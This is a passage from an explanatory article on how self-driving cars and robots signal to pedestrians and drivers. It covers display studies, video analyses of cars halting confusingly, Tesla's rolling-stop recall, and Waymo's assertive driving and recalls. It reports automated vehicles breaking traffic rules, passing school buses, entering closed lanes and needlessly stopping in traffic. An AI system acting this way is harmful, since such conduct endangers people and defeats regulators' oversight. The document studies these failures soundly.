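If a is large and positive, she would have to speed up a lot to reach the crossing point at the same time as the car, so she will probably let it pass. If a is negative, she is on course to get there first and will probably cross. For example, if the car is 3 seconds away and she is walking at 1.2 meters per second, a is −0.24 when she is 2.5 meters from the crossing point and +0.31 when she is 5 meters from it.

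The researchers used 275 encounters between drivers and pedestrians, filmed by drones, to find the boundary between people who went first and people who waited. They did the same for the vehicles. The software compares the current situation with both boundaries and gives each party a number between 0 and 1, where a number near 1 means that they seem set to go first. If s_v is the car's number and s_p is the pedestrian's, then:

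Cooperation score = s_v(1 − s_p) + s_p(1 − s_v)

If the two numbers were independent probabilities of going, the score would be the probability that exactly one party goes, which is the outcome both drivers at the four-way stop want. The display appears if the score is below 0.9 and both parties seem set to do the same thing, either go or wait. A score of 0.9 requires strong agreement about who goes, such as 0.95 for one party and 0.05 for the other.

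Sun and colleagues tested the system in virtual reality with 32 people. A self-driving car approached in one lane and a human-driven car in the other. The self-driving car had no display, a display that always came on at 25 meters, or the new one. The message was "WALK" if the car was yielding and "DON'T WALK" if it wasn't. These were the results when it yielded:

| | No display | Display at 25 m | Display for conflicts |
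|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first look to starting to cross | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Total time looking at the car | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Attention to surroundings (self-rated, 0–10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

Both displays helped people start crossing sooner, and the difference in starting time between them was small enough to be due to chance. The new display came on in every encounter when the car yielded, so it differed from the other then mainly in when it appeared. It came on in only 17 of the 32 encounters when the car didn't yield.

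The most worrying result is that pedestrians left less room for the human-driven car, which had no display, when the self-driving car had one. They were apparently paying too much attention to the self-driving car's message. In the trials where the self-driving car didn't yield, the researchers calculated how far apart in time the pedestrian and the human-driven car would have reached the point where their paths crossed. The middle half of these gaps ranged from 2 to 5 seconds when the self-driving car had no display, and from 1.4 to 3.8 seconds when it had the display that always came on at 25 meters. With the new display, the range was 1.7 to 4.5 seconds, still slightly below the range with no display.

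When a selective display stays dark, the pedestrian can't tell whether the car's plan is compatible with hers or the car hasn't seen her. One participant in the study by Colley and colleagues said they liked getting confirmation that the car had recognized them, but a selective display leaves this out whenever the software calculates that it isn't needed.

The software also had the virtual pedestrian's exact position and speed, which a real car has to estimate. It calculates a score for only one car and one pedestrian. If two pedestrians are waiting, the car may agree with one and conflict with the other, and a message meant for one will be visible to both.

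### Displays and rules on real roads

Some companies have put signals on their cars. Waymo's driverless taxis have a roof display that can show a pedestrian symbol when the taxi is yielding. Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that California and Nevada had allowed it to use turquoise marker lamps, which show other people that the car's automated driving system is on.

A US federal policy quoted by Clamann asked manufacturers to consider telling pedestrians whether the car had identified them and was yielding. Clamann calls the guidance ambiguous, and it did not specify a message, a color or a place on the car. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization published a technical report on visual communication from automated vehicles, which Colley and colleagues describe as a first effort toward a standard.

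A marker lamp is easier to standardize than a yielding signal because it means the same thing to everyone who sees it. It doesn't show whether the car will stop, but it may still affect how closely a pedestrian watches the car. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite an earlier study of a display that showed only whether a car was driving itself. Some pedestrians in that study worried that people would trust such a car too much and pay less attention around it.

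## Self-driving cars filmed in ordinary traffic

In ordinary traffic, a self-driving car's own software decides how it moves, whereas a person or a script decided in the studies of hidden drivers and displays. Nobody arranges which people the car will meet, either. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, has studied videos of such encounters for about a decade. *The Halting Problem* (2023), which he wrote with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, is named for the main problem they found. Self-driving cars often stop in the road for no obvious reason, and the people around them can't tell whether they are yielding or stuck.

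### Reading an encounter frame by frame

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) used the same kind of video analysis to study two floor-cleaning robots at a large European airport. They recorded six hours of video, watched all of it and picked out 40 episodes that had gone wrong, gone unusually smoothly, or looked especially typical or odd. They discussed each episode as a group, then chose 22 shorter clips to transcribe movement by movement.

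Analysts who work this way look at the order of events and the time between them. A pedestrian who steps back before a robot turns toward her is making room for it, but if she steps back a second after it turns, she is dodging it.

They infer what a movement meant to someone from what that person did next. If a car slows down and a pedestrian steps off the curb, she has evidently taken it to be yielding, whatever the software was doing. The technique comes from the study of conversation, where a reply shows how the listener understood the previous remark. It also doesn't depend on people's memories of what they looked at, which the windshield experiment gave good reason to doubt.

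The method can't show how often encounters fail, because analysts choose clips for what they reveal. Brown and colleagues call quantitative evaluation irrelevant to their approach. When videos come from the internet, the people who uploaded them have also chosen which ones to share.

The same collection of posted videos can fit failure rates that differ by a factor of ten, depending on how much more likely people are to post failures. If one encounter in 1,000 goes wrong and people are 50 times as likely to post it as one that doesn't, about 5% of posted encounters will show a failure. The share will also be about 5% if one encounter in 100 goes wrong and people are only five times as likely to post it. A single clip can still show that a certain kind of failure happens, and how it unfolds.

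### Requests, offers and refusals

Brown, in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, lists five basic elements of movement that road users can combine to communicate: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. He drew up the list with Eric Laurier and Vinkhuyzen, using video of traffic in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States. Some simple examples:

| Element | What another road user may take it to mean |
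|---|---|
| Gap | A widening gap offers space, and a closing gap refuses it |
| Speed | Easing off lets someone in, and speeding up claims the space |
| Position | Edging into an intersection claims the next turn |
| Indicating | A turn signal asks for room |
| Stopping | A stop where the car could have kept going gives way |

Indicating is explicit communication, and the other four are implicit.

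Most messages combine several elements, and they depend on what came just before. A driver on a busy highway turns on her signal to request a lane change. A driver behind her in the next lane offers her space by slowing to open a gap. She accepts by moving over. If she stays where she is, he will probably conclude that she doesn't want the space and close the gap.

*Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022) points out that traffic rules often only require drivers to yield to oncoming traffic and proceed when safe, without specifying how large a safety margin a robot driver should keep. A car can therefore obey the same rule while leaving a small gap or a large one, but other drivers will interpret the two differently.

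Brown's earlier work on automated cars showed what happens when software handles only part of such an exchange. *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017), which he wrote with Laurier, used public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving cars. *The Social Life of Autonomous Cars* (Brown, 2017) describes a collection of 93 clips totaling 10.5 hours. Most showed Autopilot, which at the time could stay in its lane, keep its distance from the car ahead, and change lanes after the driver turned on the signal. Nine clips, 11 minutes in all, showed Google's cars. Autopilot drove without incident most of the time.

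In one clip, a Tesla driver signaled left to make room for a pickup truck joining the highway. A silver car behind him in the left lane stopped accelerating to let him in, but Autopilot kept the Tesla where it was. The silver car's driver apparently took this as a refusal and sped up again. Autopilot then calculated that the lane change was still safe and moved over in front of the silver car. The Tesla driver admitted that the other driver hadn't really been encouraging the move.

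Every movement in that exchange may have been safe, but the other driver had withdrawn the offer of space before the Tesla acted on it. The Tesla's driver had requested the lane change, and the software determined when to make it. He could have seen the silver car make room, but the lane-change function only checked whether the space was clear.

The gap between two self-driving cars can also look like an offer that nobody intended. In another clip, two Google cars were approaching an intersection one behind the other when a human driver crossed a four-lane highway and squeezed between them. The head of Google's project played the clip at a conference as an example of baffling human behavior. Brown suggests that the driver saw the space between the cars as an invitation. A car that stays two seconds behind another at 30 kilometers per hour leaves almost 17 meters, more than three car lengths,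 so a safe following distance can easily look like an offer. But Brown also allows that the driver may simply have forced his way in, and the video doesn't show whether he thought anyone had offered him the space.

### A family at the curb

*The Halting Problem* draws on 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts trying out self-driving cars. In one example, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), a family of four is standing at the curb of a residential street in the United States, with no pedestrian crossing, as a driverless car approaches.

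| What happens | How the other side could read it | What the other side does |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows down | It may be offering to let them cross | The two adults wave it on |
| The adults wave | They decline the offer and want the car to go first | The car stops right next to them |
| The car stands still for 11 seconds | It is waiting for them after all | The family starts to cross |
| The family steps into the road | They have accepted | The car starts to move |
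| The car moves | It is no longer yielding | The family jumps back onto the sidewalk |

A passenger in the back seat then rolled down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

The car failed to respond to a wave to go ahead and stopped instead. It then moved off even though the family had started walking, which was a signal to stay. The family had reasonably taken the stop for yielding, because the car had stood beside them for 11 seconds, and they had no warning that it was about to move. A human driver who had decided to go after all might have rolled forward a little first, or waved back.

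The car could have handled the encounter well by driving on when the adults waved, so that the family could cross behind it, or by waiting until they were across. Waiting would have lost them 11 seconds, but nobody would have had to jump. The danger came from the car switching between these options just as the family committed to crossing.

Brown attributes this to the car's inability to understand social signals, but the video can't show what the software had calculated. The car may have pulled away because the software failed to detect the wave, or because the family had stood still for so long that the software no longer predicted they would cross. Better gesture recognition would fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

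Brown (2021) pointed out in *The halting problem*, a talk given while the project was under way, that halts like these don't break any traffic rules and are often safe, but they violate other people's expectations about what should happen next, and when. The car at the curb could have followed every traffic rule and still been neither predictable nor legible.

### Hesitating at a four-way stop

Timing matters even more at a four-way stop, where everyone has already stopped. In one clip that Brown described in 2017, a Google car reached the intersection just before a white car on the cross street, so it was the Google car's turn. It edged forward, as human drivers do, but too weakly to look as if it was going. The other driver took this for hesitation and went first. The Google car braked abruptly, and the driver behind it had to brake too.

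So the car has to creep forward far or fast enough for others to see that it means to go. Google's engineers had to get the size of this movement right, as the robot arm's designers did with its exaggerated reach. Some human drivers also tailgated Google's cars, apparently using the short gap to ask them to hurry through intersections.

Nine years later, in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, Brown described similar trouble in self-driving cars he had filmed in the United States. They stop at an intersection and take a very long time to decide whether to go. When they do move, another car sometimes moves at the same moment, and they stop again.

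Some more invented numbers show how a slow decision can cause this. Suppose a driver on the cross street initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the self-driving car will let her go first. Suppose also that during each second, half of the drivers who mean to go first and haven't yet moved will pull away, while those who are yielding stay put. If the car is still standing there after t seconds, the probability that it is yielding is:

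p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−t))

This is 67% after one second, 80% after two and 89% after three. With the original payoffs for the four-way stop, she should go once it passes 83%, which takes about 2.3 seconds. If the software needs three seconds to decide that it is the car's turn, the car will pull out just after she does. She isn't being impatient, because while the software was deciding, the car seemed to her to be letting her go first.

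The problem is harder after both cars have stopped again, because each has seen the other start and then stop. Brown notes that people resolve this with a gesture, the horn or a glance. A driverless car could instead decide sooner, or make a short, definite movement while it still has the right of way.

### Backing up to let someone go first

If a car can claim its turn by rolling forward, it should also be able to yield by rolling backward. In a 2016 simulation by Dorsa Sadigh, Shankar Sastry, Sanjit Seshia and Anca Dragan, a self-driving car at an intersection backed up slightly so that a human driver would go first. Nobody had programmed this gesture, which came out of the planning software, as the robot arm's wide swing did.

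Planning software for self-driving cars traditionally predicts where other cars will go and stays out of their way, as if their paths were fixed. Sadigh and colleagues instead treated a human driver's next move as a response to the self-driving car's. They assumed that the driver chooses whatever scores best on a reward function R_H, which gives credit for things such as making progress and avoiding a collision. They used demonstrations of human driving to estimate how much each of these matters, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

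If x is the current situation, u_R the car's planned movement and u_H the driver's, the model predicts that she will respond with:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The software then chooses the car's movement with that response in mind:

u_R* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here R_R is the car's own reward. When the researchers included a reward for getting the human through the intersection first, the software found by search that backing up would make her want to go.

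The gesture also makes sense as legible motion. Backing up wastes a little effort if the car is going to wait, but more if it is about to cross, because it then has to make up the lost ground. An observer who compares the two cases should conclude that the car is going to wait.

However, the software was planning to change what the driver did, whether or not she understood why. The same approach made the simulated car merge in front of a human to make her slow down. A real driver who had never seen a car back away from an intersection might also suspect a fault, and a car waiting close behind would leave no room to reverse.

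### When stopping is not safe

Companies have good reason to make a car stop when its software is unsure, because a stationary car can't run into anyone and the pause gives the software time to work out what to do. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reports Cruise's explanation that its cars sometimes enter a "fail state" and pause for long periods because they err on the side of caution. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car falls back to. The car slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights.

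Hannah Pelikan, who studies human–robot interaction at Linköping University and works with Brown, argues that this treats a stop as a break from the interaction. People have no such "time-out mode", she told Stockholm University. When a car stops in front of people, they have to interpret the stop and respond to it. Brown compares such a stop to a pause in conversation, which speakers use on purpose, for instance to get attention. Drivers pause to yield, so other people naturally take a self-driving car's pause for yielding.

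This matters more because the cars didn't stop only in emergencies. In the videos that Brown and his coauthors studied, the cars most often responded to unusual situations by simply halting, and some of those situations were barely unusual. Brown's examples include a driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop and a traffic cone that was slightly out of place.

Planning clearer movements may not help if another part of the machine can cancel them. Fraune and Knepper explain that when a mobile robot's safety system is triggered, it typically causes an emergency stop that overrides any considerate movement the designers had planned. A robot can therefore be most confusing when it is closest to people.

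A stop may protect the passengers and anyone in front of the car but create problems for other bystanders. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected publicly documented incidents from 2022 to 2026. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. In 2026, a driverless car in Austin reportedly stopped in front of an ambulance crew responding to a fatal shooting.

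In a 2022 incident similar to the one at the curb, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car because its headlights were off. The car stopped, then moved forward after the officer had walked away, which a human driver wouldn't take to mean the stop was over. It then stopped again with its hazard lights on.

Tandon and colleagues also blame a sudden stop for worsening a pedestrian's injuries after a car ran over her and pinned her under a tire. This appears to be the October 2023 accident in which a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck. But according to the company's account, which Brown quotes, the Cruise car stopped and then tried to pull over to avoid causing further safety problems, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. She was dragged because the car tried to clear the road, so a rule that cars must always get out of the way could also injure people.

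More specifically, Pelikan suggests that a vehicle should be able to detect when people are making space for it, and then accelerate quickly to use it. That would have resolved the encounter with the family as soon as the adults waved, provided the software could tell a wave meaning "go" from one meaning "stop".

### People who step aside

People usually adjust to a machine that can't adjust to them. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) studied a self-driving shuttle on trial in the old center of Sion, a Swiss town of about 35,000 people. The shuttle followed a fixed route at no more than 20 kilometers per hour and stopped for any unexpected obstacle. The law required a human operator on board.

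One street on the route was 2.40 meters wide and the shuttle was 2.11 meters wide, which left about 15 centimeters on each side. A pedestrian coming the other way had to wait at the end of the street until the shuttle came out. In wider places, people stopped, moved to the side, turned to face the shuttle and watched it pass. The operator often thanked them with a wave or a smile.

In eight hours of video, Mlynář found 35 cases of this and selected 18 for close study. He chose those in which the operator acknowledged the pedestrian, or the pedestrian visibly stopped walking beforehand or started again afterwards. These are sensible criteria for deciding whether somebody was giving way. But because the operator's thanks helped a case qualify, the 18 cases can't be used to estimate how often operators thanked people.

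Mlynář and colleagues also point out that pedestrians step aside for ordinary cars, motorcycles and wheelbarrows, and nothing on the shuttle indicated that it was driverless. So the study doesn't show that people do more for a self-driving vehicle than for any other. It does show that a person on board completed the exchange, by thanking the pedestrian who had made room for the shuttle. If the operator is removed, somebody will have to decide whether the shuttle should thank people, and how.

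People had to work harder to get around the airport robots. In one clip, a robot halted directly in the path of a couple and a mother with her child, although it would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going. All four people stopped. After a few seconds they began to walk around it, one pair on each side. The robot then started again and headed into the new path of the mother and child, and she had to pull the child along, almost running, to get past. As at the curb, people took the machine's halt to mean that they could go, but it moved when they did.

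In another clip, the robot steered toward a small gap between the first two people in a line at a café. They moved apart to let it through. It stopped and wiggled from side to side, so the second person moved farther back. The robot then turned away and went around the line, and the third person had to get out of its way. Its movements had worked as a request for space, but it didn't use the space people gave it. Unlike the people, the robot apparently didn't recognize that they were standing in a line and that the gap led only to the counter.

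Brown and colleagues acknowledge that these delays were brief and that the robots mostly avoided collisions. The cleaning staff found the robots useful, but had to take over when one got too close to people. They preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter.

Help from other road users can make a self-driving vehicle look more capable than it is. If pedestrians in Sion step aside in time, the shuttle doesn't have to stop suddenly, and the trip looks smooth in a log of stops. A company that counts only collisions and blocked roads will miss the encounters in which people prevented a problem.

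### Selected clips and old software

The companies have far better records than anyone on YouTube, but the University of Copenhagen quotes Brown and his team as calling the cars' actual performance a well-kept trade secret. Researchers therefore rely on what other people choose to film, and it isn't clear which way this biases the evidence. An enthusiast may leave out an embarrassing drive, or post it because it is funny. Someone stuck behind a stopped robotaxi has no reason to film the ones that went by normally.

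A camera inside the car records the passenger's view, so it may not show whether a pedestrian could see an empty seat or what was happening behind her. Analysts can infer how she interpreted the car's movement from what she did next, but they usually can't ask her, and sometimes more than one explanation fits.

The best-known clips also feature outdated software, so they can't show how current versions behave. The Google clips are about ten years old, and *The Halting Problem* appeared in 2023. Waymo's cars used to wait politely at stop signs but now drive more assertively, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025).

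Brown's account of cars hesitating in the United States is more recent, but the university's article doesn't name the companies or date the footage. The airport study is a better answer to the objection, because cleaning robots share little with a Tesla or a robotaxi except that they also stop when unsure, and they confused people in the same way. This suggests that the confusion comes from treating a stop as neutral, and that it will recur in any machine designed on that assumption.

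Newer clips don't necessarily support this explanation, though. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, describes a viral video from December 2025 in which two Waymos had touched and stopped in the street, blocking a third. All three cars were driverless, so a failure to read human drivers can't have been the cause.

Tandon and colleagues extend the record to 2026, but they too collected incidents because something had gone wrong. Their list doesn't count the trips that went well, so it can't show whether the problem is getting rarer as the software improves or more common as companies put more cars on the road.

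IEEE P3474, a draft engineering standard, proposes typical encounters, such as an unclear right of way, and measures of whether a vehicle's behavior is understandable and predictable to the people around it. Tests like these could show how often a vehicle's behavior meets those criteria, at least in the encounters the standard includes. For real streets, a company could use its own logs to count how often its cars stop for a pedestrian and calculate the share of those stops in which the car starts to move within a second of the pedestrian stepping off the curb.

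## Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's assertive driving

A carmaker can fix a car's hesitation by making it drive more like a person. But people routinely break traffic rules, so a company that copies them has to decide which rules its cars may break and when. Tesla decided in 2020 that its cars could roll through some stop signs. Waymo, whose taxis were known for driving timidly, began making them more assertive in 2025. US regulators have since forced changes at both companies.

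### A rolling stop with seven conditions

In October 2020, Tesla sent a small group of owners a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which drives the car while the owner supervises. It included a function called "rolling stop". Tesla later described the function to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping, but only if:

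- the owner had enabled the function;
- the intersection was an all-way stop;
- the car was already traveling below 5.6 miles per hour;
- the software detected no relevant moving cars nearby;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- the car had a good enough view while approaching;
- every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

Otherwise, the car came to a complete stop. CarExpert reports that rolling stops were part of a driving mode called "Assertive", in which the car also followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often.

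Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. All 53,822 recalled cars had the "defect", because the software was working as Tesla had designed it. Tesla switched the function off with a software update, so no owner had to visit a garage.

Tesla said in its filing that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, and NHTSA gave essentially the same reason in its notice. Neither estimated the size of the increase, and Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths in the 15 months since it had released the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, insisted that "there were no safety issues". In a comment quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), he said the car just slowed to about 2 miles per hour and carried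 on if the view was clear.

Musk had a point about the speed, since even at 5.6 miles per hour, a car that brakes firmly stops in about 60 centimeters. But the car could brake only for people its software had detected, and the same software had to establish that the intersection was empty. A full stop gives the software more time to detect people and an overlooked pedestrian more time to get clear. Rare mistakes also add up across a fleet. If each of the 53,822 cars made one rolling stop a day, and the software missed a relevant pedestrian in one of every million stops, that would happen about once every 19 days.

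Tesla can't easily defend the function as a way of communicating with other people, because the cars were supposed to roll only when nobody else was around. It's unclear from the filing whether a driver already stopped on the cross street would have counted as "relevant", since her car wasn't moving. If she didn't count, a Tesla might have rolled through in front of her, even though she was the person who most needed to know whether it would wait.

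A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was recalling all 362,758 vehicles with the test software because the software could behave unsafely around intersections and didn't always follow speed limits. NHTSA's examples included going straight from a turn-only lane and, again, failing to stop completely.

Many human drivers fail to stop completely too. John Trinkaus, a New York business professor, repeatedly counted full stops at one stop sign between 1979 and the 1990s. Only a minority of drivers stopped fully at the start, and almost none did by the end. A single sign can't give a national rate, but the habit is common enough to have a nickname, the "California stop". One San Francisco resident told The Wall Street Journal that she rolls through stop signs herself when it is safe. She doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely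 trust a Waymo to judge when rolling is safe.

Police deal with individual drivers who roll through stop signs, whereas NHTSA regulates what manufacturers build. Once Tesla wrote rolling stops into its software, they became part of the product, and the agency could treat them as a defect even though nobody had been hurt.

### "Confidently assertive"

Waymo had the opposite reputation, for waiting politely at stop signs and letting other drivers in. One regular passenger told the Journal that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture.

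In December 2025, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed to do this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

A power failure in San Francisco the same month supported his argument. When traffic lights go dark, California drivers are supposed to treat the intersection as an all-way stop, so drivers across much of the city had to work out whose turn it was. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) records that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo later updated its software to handle dark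 signals better.

Assertive driving can also make a car easier to read. When a robotaxi pulls out promptly on its turn, the driver across the intersection is less unsure of what it will do than with the hesitant cars that Brown and his colleagues filmed. Some residents of robotaxi cities have learned to cut in front of the cars, and prompt driving gives them less reason to do so.

But some of the Journal's examples show behavior that makes a car harder to read. At a multilane four-way stop, a Waymo accelerated alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Many human drivers do this, and other drivers can at least see it happening. Seconds later, the same Waymo changed lanes without signaling, which had no benefit and gave everyone nearby no warning. A company that imitates confident drivers has to copy their clear movements without copying their carelessness.

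Marc Schreiber was in a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, and the car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. He was "taken off guard" and guessed, correctly, that Waymo had made its cars more aggressive. The car had waited until he was out of its path, and a human taxi driver might well have done the same. Schreiber was startled partly because the Waymos he knew didn't drive this way.

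People learn a car's habits over months, but a company can change them across its fleet with an update. In the payoffs for the four-way stop, a driver who is 95% sure that the other car will wait should go, because going is worth 0.45 on average and waiting is worth −0.95. If an update means the car now waits only half the time, going is worth −4.5 and waiting −0.5. Until the driver notices the change, she will still choose to go, even though waiting is now better.

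Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a more straightforward violation in September 2025. Two officers looking for impaired drivers were discussing how human Waymos had become when one of the cars made a U-turn in front of them, past a sign prohibiting it. They pulled it over. A Waymo employee apologized through the car's speaker and promised to look into it, but California police had no way to cite a car without a driver. Ludwick wouldn't comment on particular incidents, and an observer couldn't tell whether the illegal turn was a deliberate trade-off or a failure to recognize the sign.

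### Ranking the rules

Ludwick's example of a deliberate trade-off was a delivery truck stopped on a street with a double yellow line. Drivers are not supposed to cross the line or obstruct traffic. A human would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. A car that never crossed the line could be stuck there for hours, though a strict reader of the law might say that only the truck is obstructing traffic.

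Andrea Censi and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to handle such conflicts in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. In their system, each rule is a function that gives a possible course of events a violation score. The score is zero if the car keeps the rule and rises with the seriousness of the violation. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule r that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule r′ that x violates less:

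whenever r(x) > r(y), some r′ ranked above r has r′(x) < r′(y)

The planner therefore breaks a less important rule when it has to, and breaks it as little as possible. Engineers can leave some pairs of rules unranked. The rulebook may then not determine which of two plans is better, which shows the engineers where they still have a decision to make.

Suppose the delivery truck will stay for two minutes and an oncoming car will have passed in eight seconds. The scores below are invented, and the rule against obstructing traffic allows a grace period of 20 seconds.

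| | Wait for the truck | Pass at once | Pass after the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of a collision | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seconds of obstruction after the first 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Meters driven over the double yellow line | 0 | 25 | 25 |

If the car ranks avoiding collisions first, not obstructing traffic second and not crossing the line third, it lets the oncoming car go by and then passes the truck. If not crossing the line ranks above not obstructing traffic, it waits the full two minutes. Under either ranking, it does not pull out in front of the oncoming car.

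Under a strict ranking, any violation of a more important rule outweighs every violation of a less important one, so without the grace period the car would cross the double line whenever somebody ahead paused for two seconds to drop off a passenger. Publishing the order of the rules would help a regulator, but she would also need to know how the software scores each violation.

### School buses and closed lanes

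Two of Waymo's recalls involved mistakes in setting priorities, whatever method its planner uses. In the first, cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software included features to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be impeding the bus and moved the car on.

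These features caused no such problem until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars stopped correctly for a bus that was signaling everyone to stay put, but then misread it as preparing to leave. A bad ranking can thus go unnoticed until a change elsewhere in the software creates the conflict the ranking was meant to settle.

Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated all 3,067 cars so that they no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo's November 5 letter giving assurances about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the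 fix.

That can't explain what happened in Austin on January 12, 2026, when a person made the mistake. In the preliminary findings of *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

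Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four before the Waymo moved and one behind it. If their drivers were typical of that street, a car that drove as local drivers do would have passed the bus too. Talk1370 reports that another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on March 25, and that the NTSB added the incident to its investigation.

The second recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that failed to recognize the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It suspended freeway driving, changed the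 priorities, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and began returning to freeways on June 25.

The fix didn't prevent further incidents. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, officers hold back the traffic behind them, typically by weaving across the lanes, so they communicate largely through how their cars move. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

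On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collision on Route 101, but it paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets while continuing to operate on city streets. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

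None of this shows that Waymo's assertive style caused the freeway incidents. Even a cautiously programmed car can drive into a closure that its software hasn't recognized. But assertive driving makes such errors worse, because a car that enters a closed lane at speed leaves workers less time to react than one that enters slowly.

### Citing a car with no driver

A 2024 law that took effect in July 2026 gives California police an option the officers in San Bruno didn't have. An officer who sees a driverless car commit a traffic violation can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice with the registration papers in the car and may also tell the car's remote operator about it. The manufacturer must send the notice to the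 DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car was putting people at risk.

A notice carries no specified penalty, according to the Assembly's background paper, while a human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose her license. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department depends on companies to report their own violations. A company that fails to forward a notice in time can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

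Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, says in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that "just keeping score" may be enough to motivate it. Waymo's parking tickets offer some support for his view of fines. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that the company's cars in San Francisco received 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to July 19. The fines came to nearly $1 million, or less than $120 a ticket. They evidently didn't stop the number of tickets from rising, although Waymo was also carrying far more passengers.

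A score matters more if the regulator can act on it. Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the agency could also restrict how many cars a company operates and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. The freeway ban is one such restriction, since it did not affect Waymo's service on city streets.

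Notices will still not cover much of what confuses people. For example, an officer could cite the U-turn in San Bruno, but probably not the car that startled Schreiber.

### What crash totals leave out

Waymo's best evidence is its crash record. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter also cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo had cited only 100 million miles to the Journal in December 2025, so many of the miles in the analysis probably date from the assertive period. If assertive driving had made the cars much more dangerous, the overall figure should be worse, although a moderate change may not show up in a long-run average.

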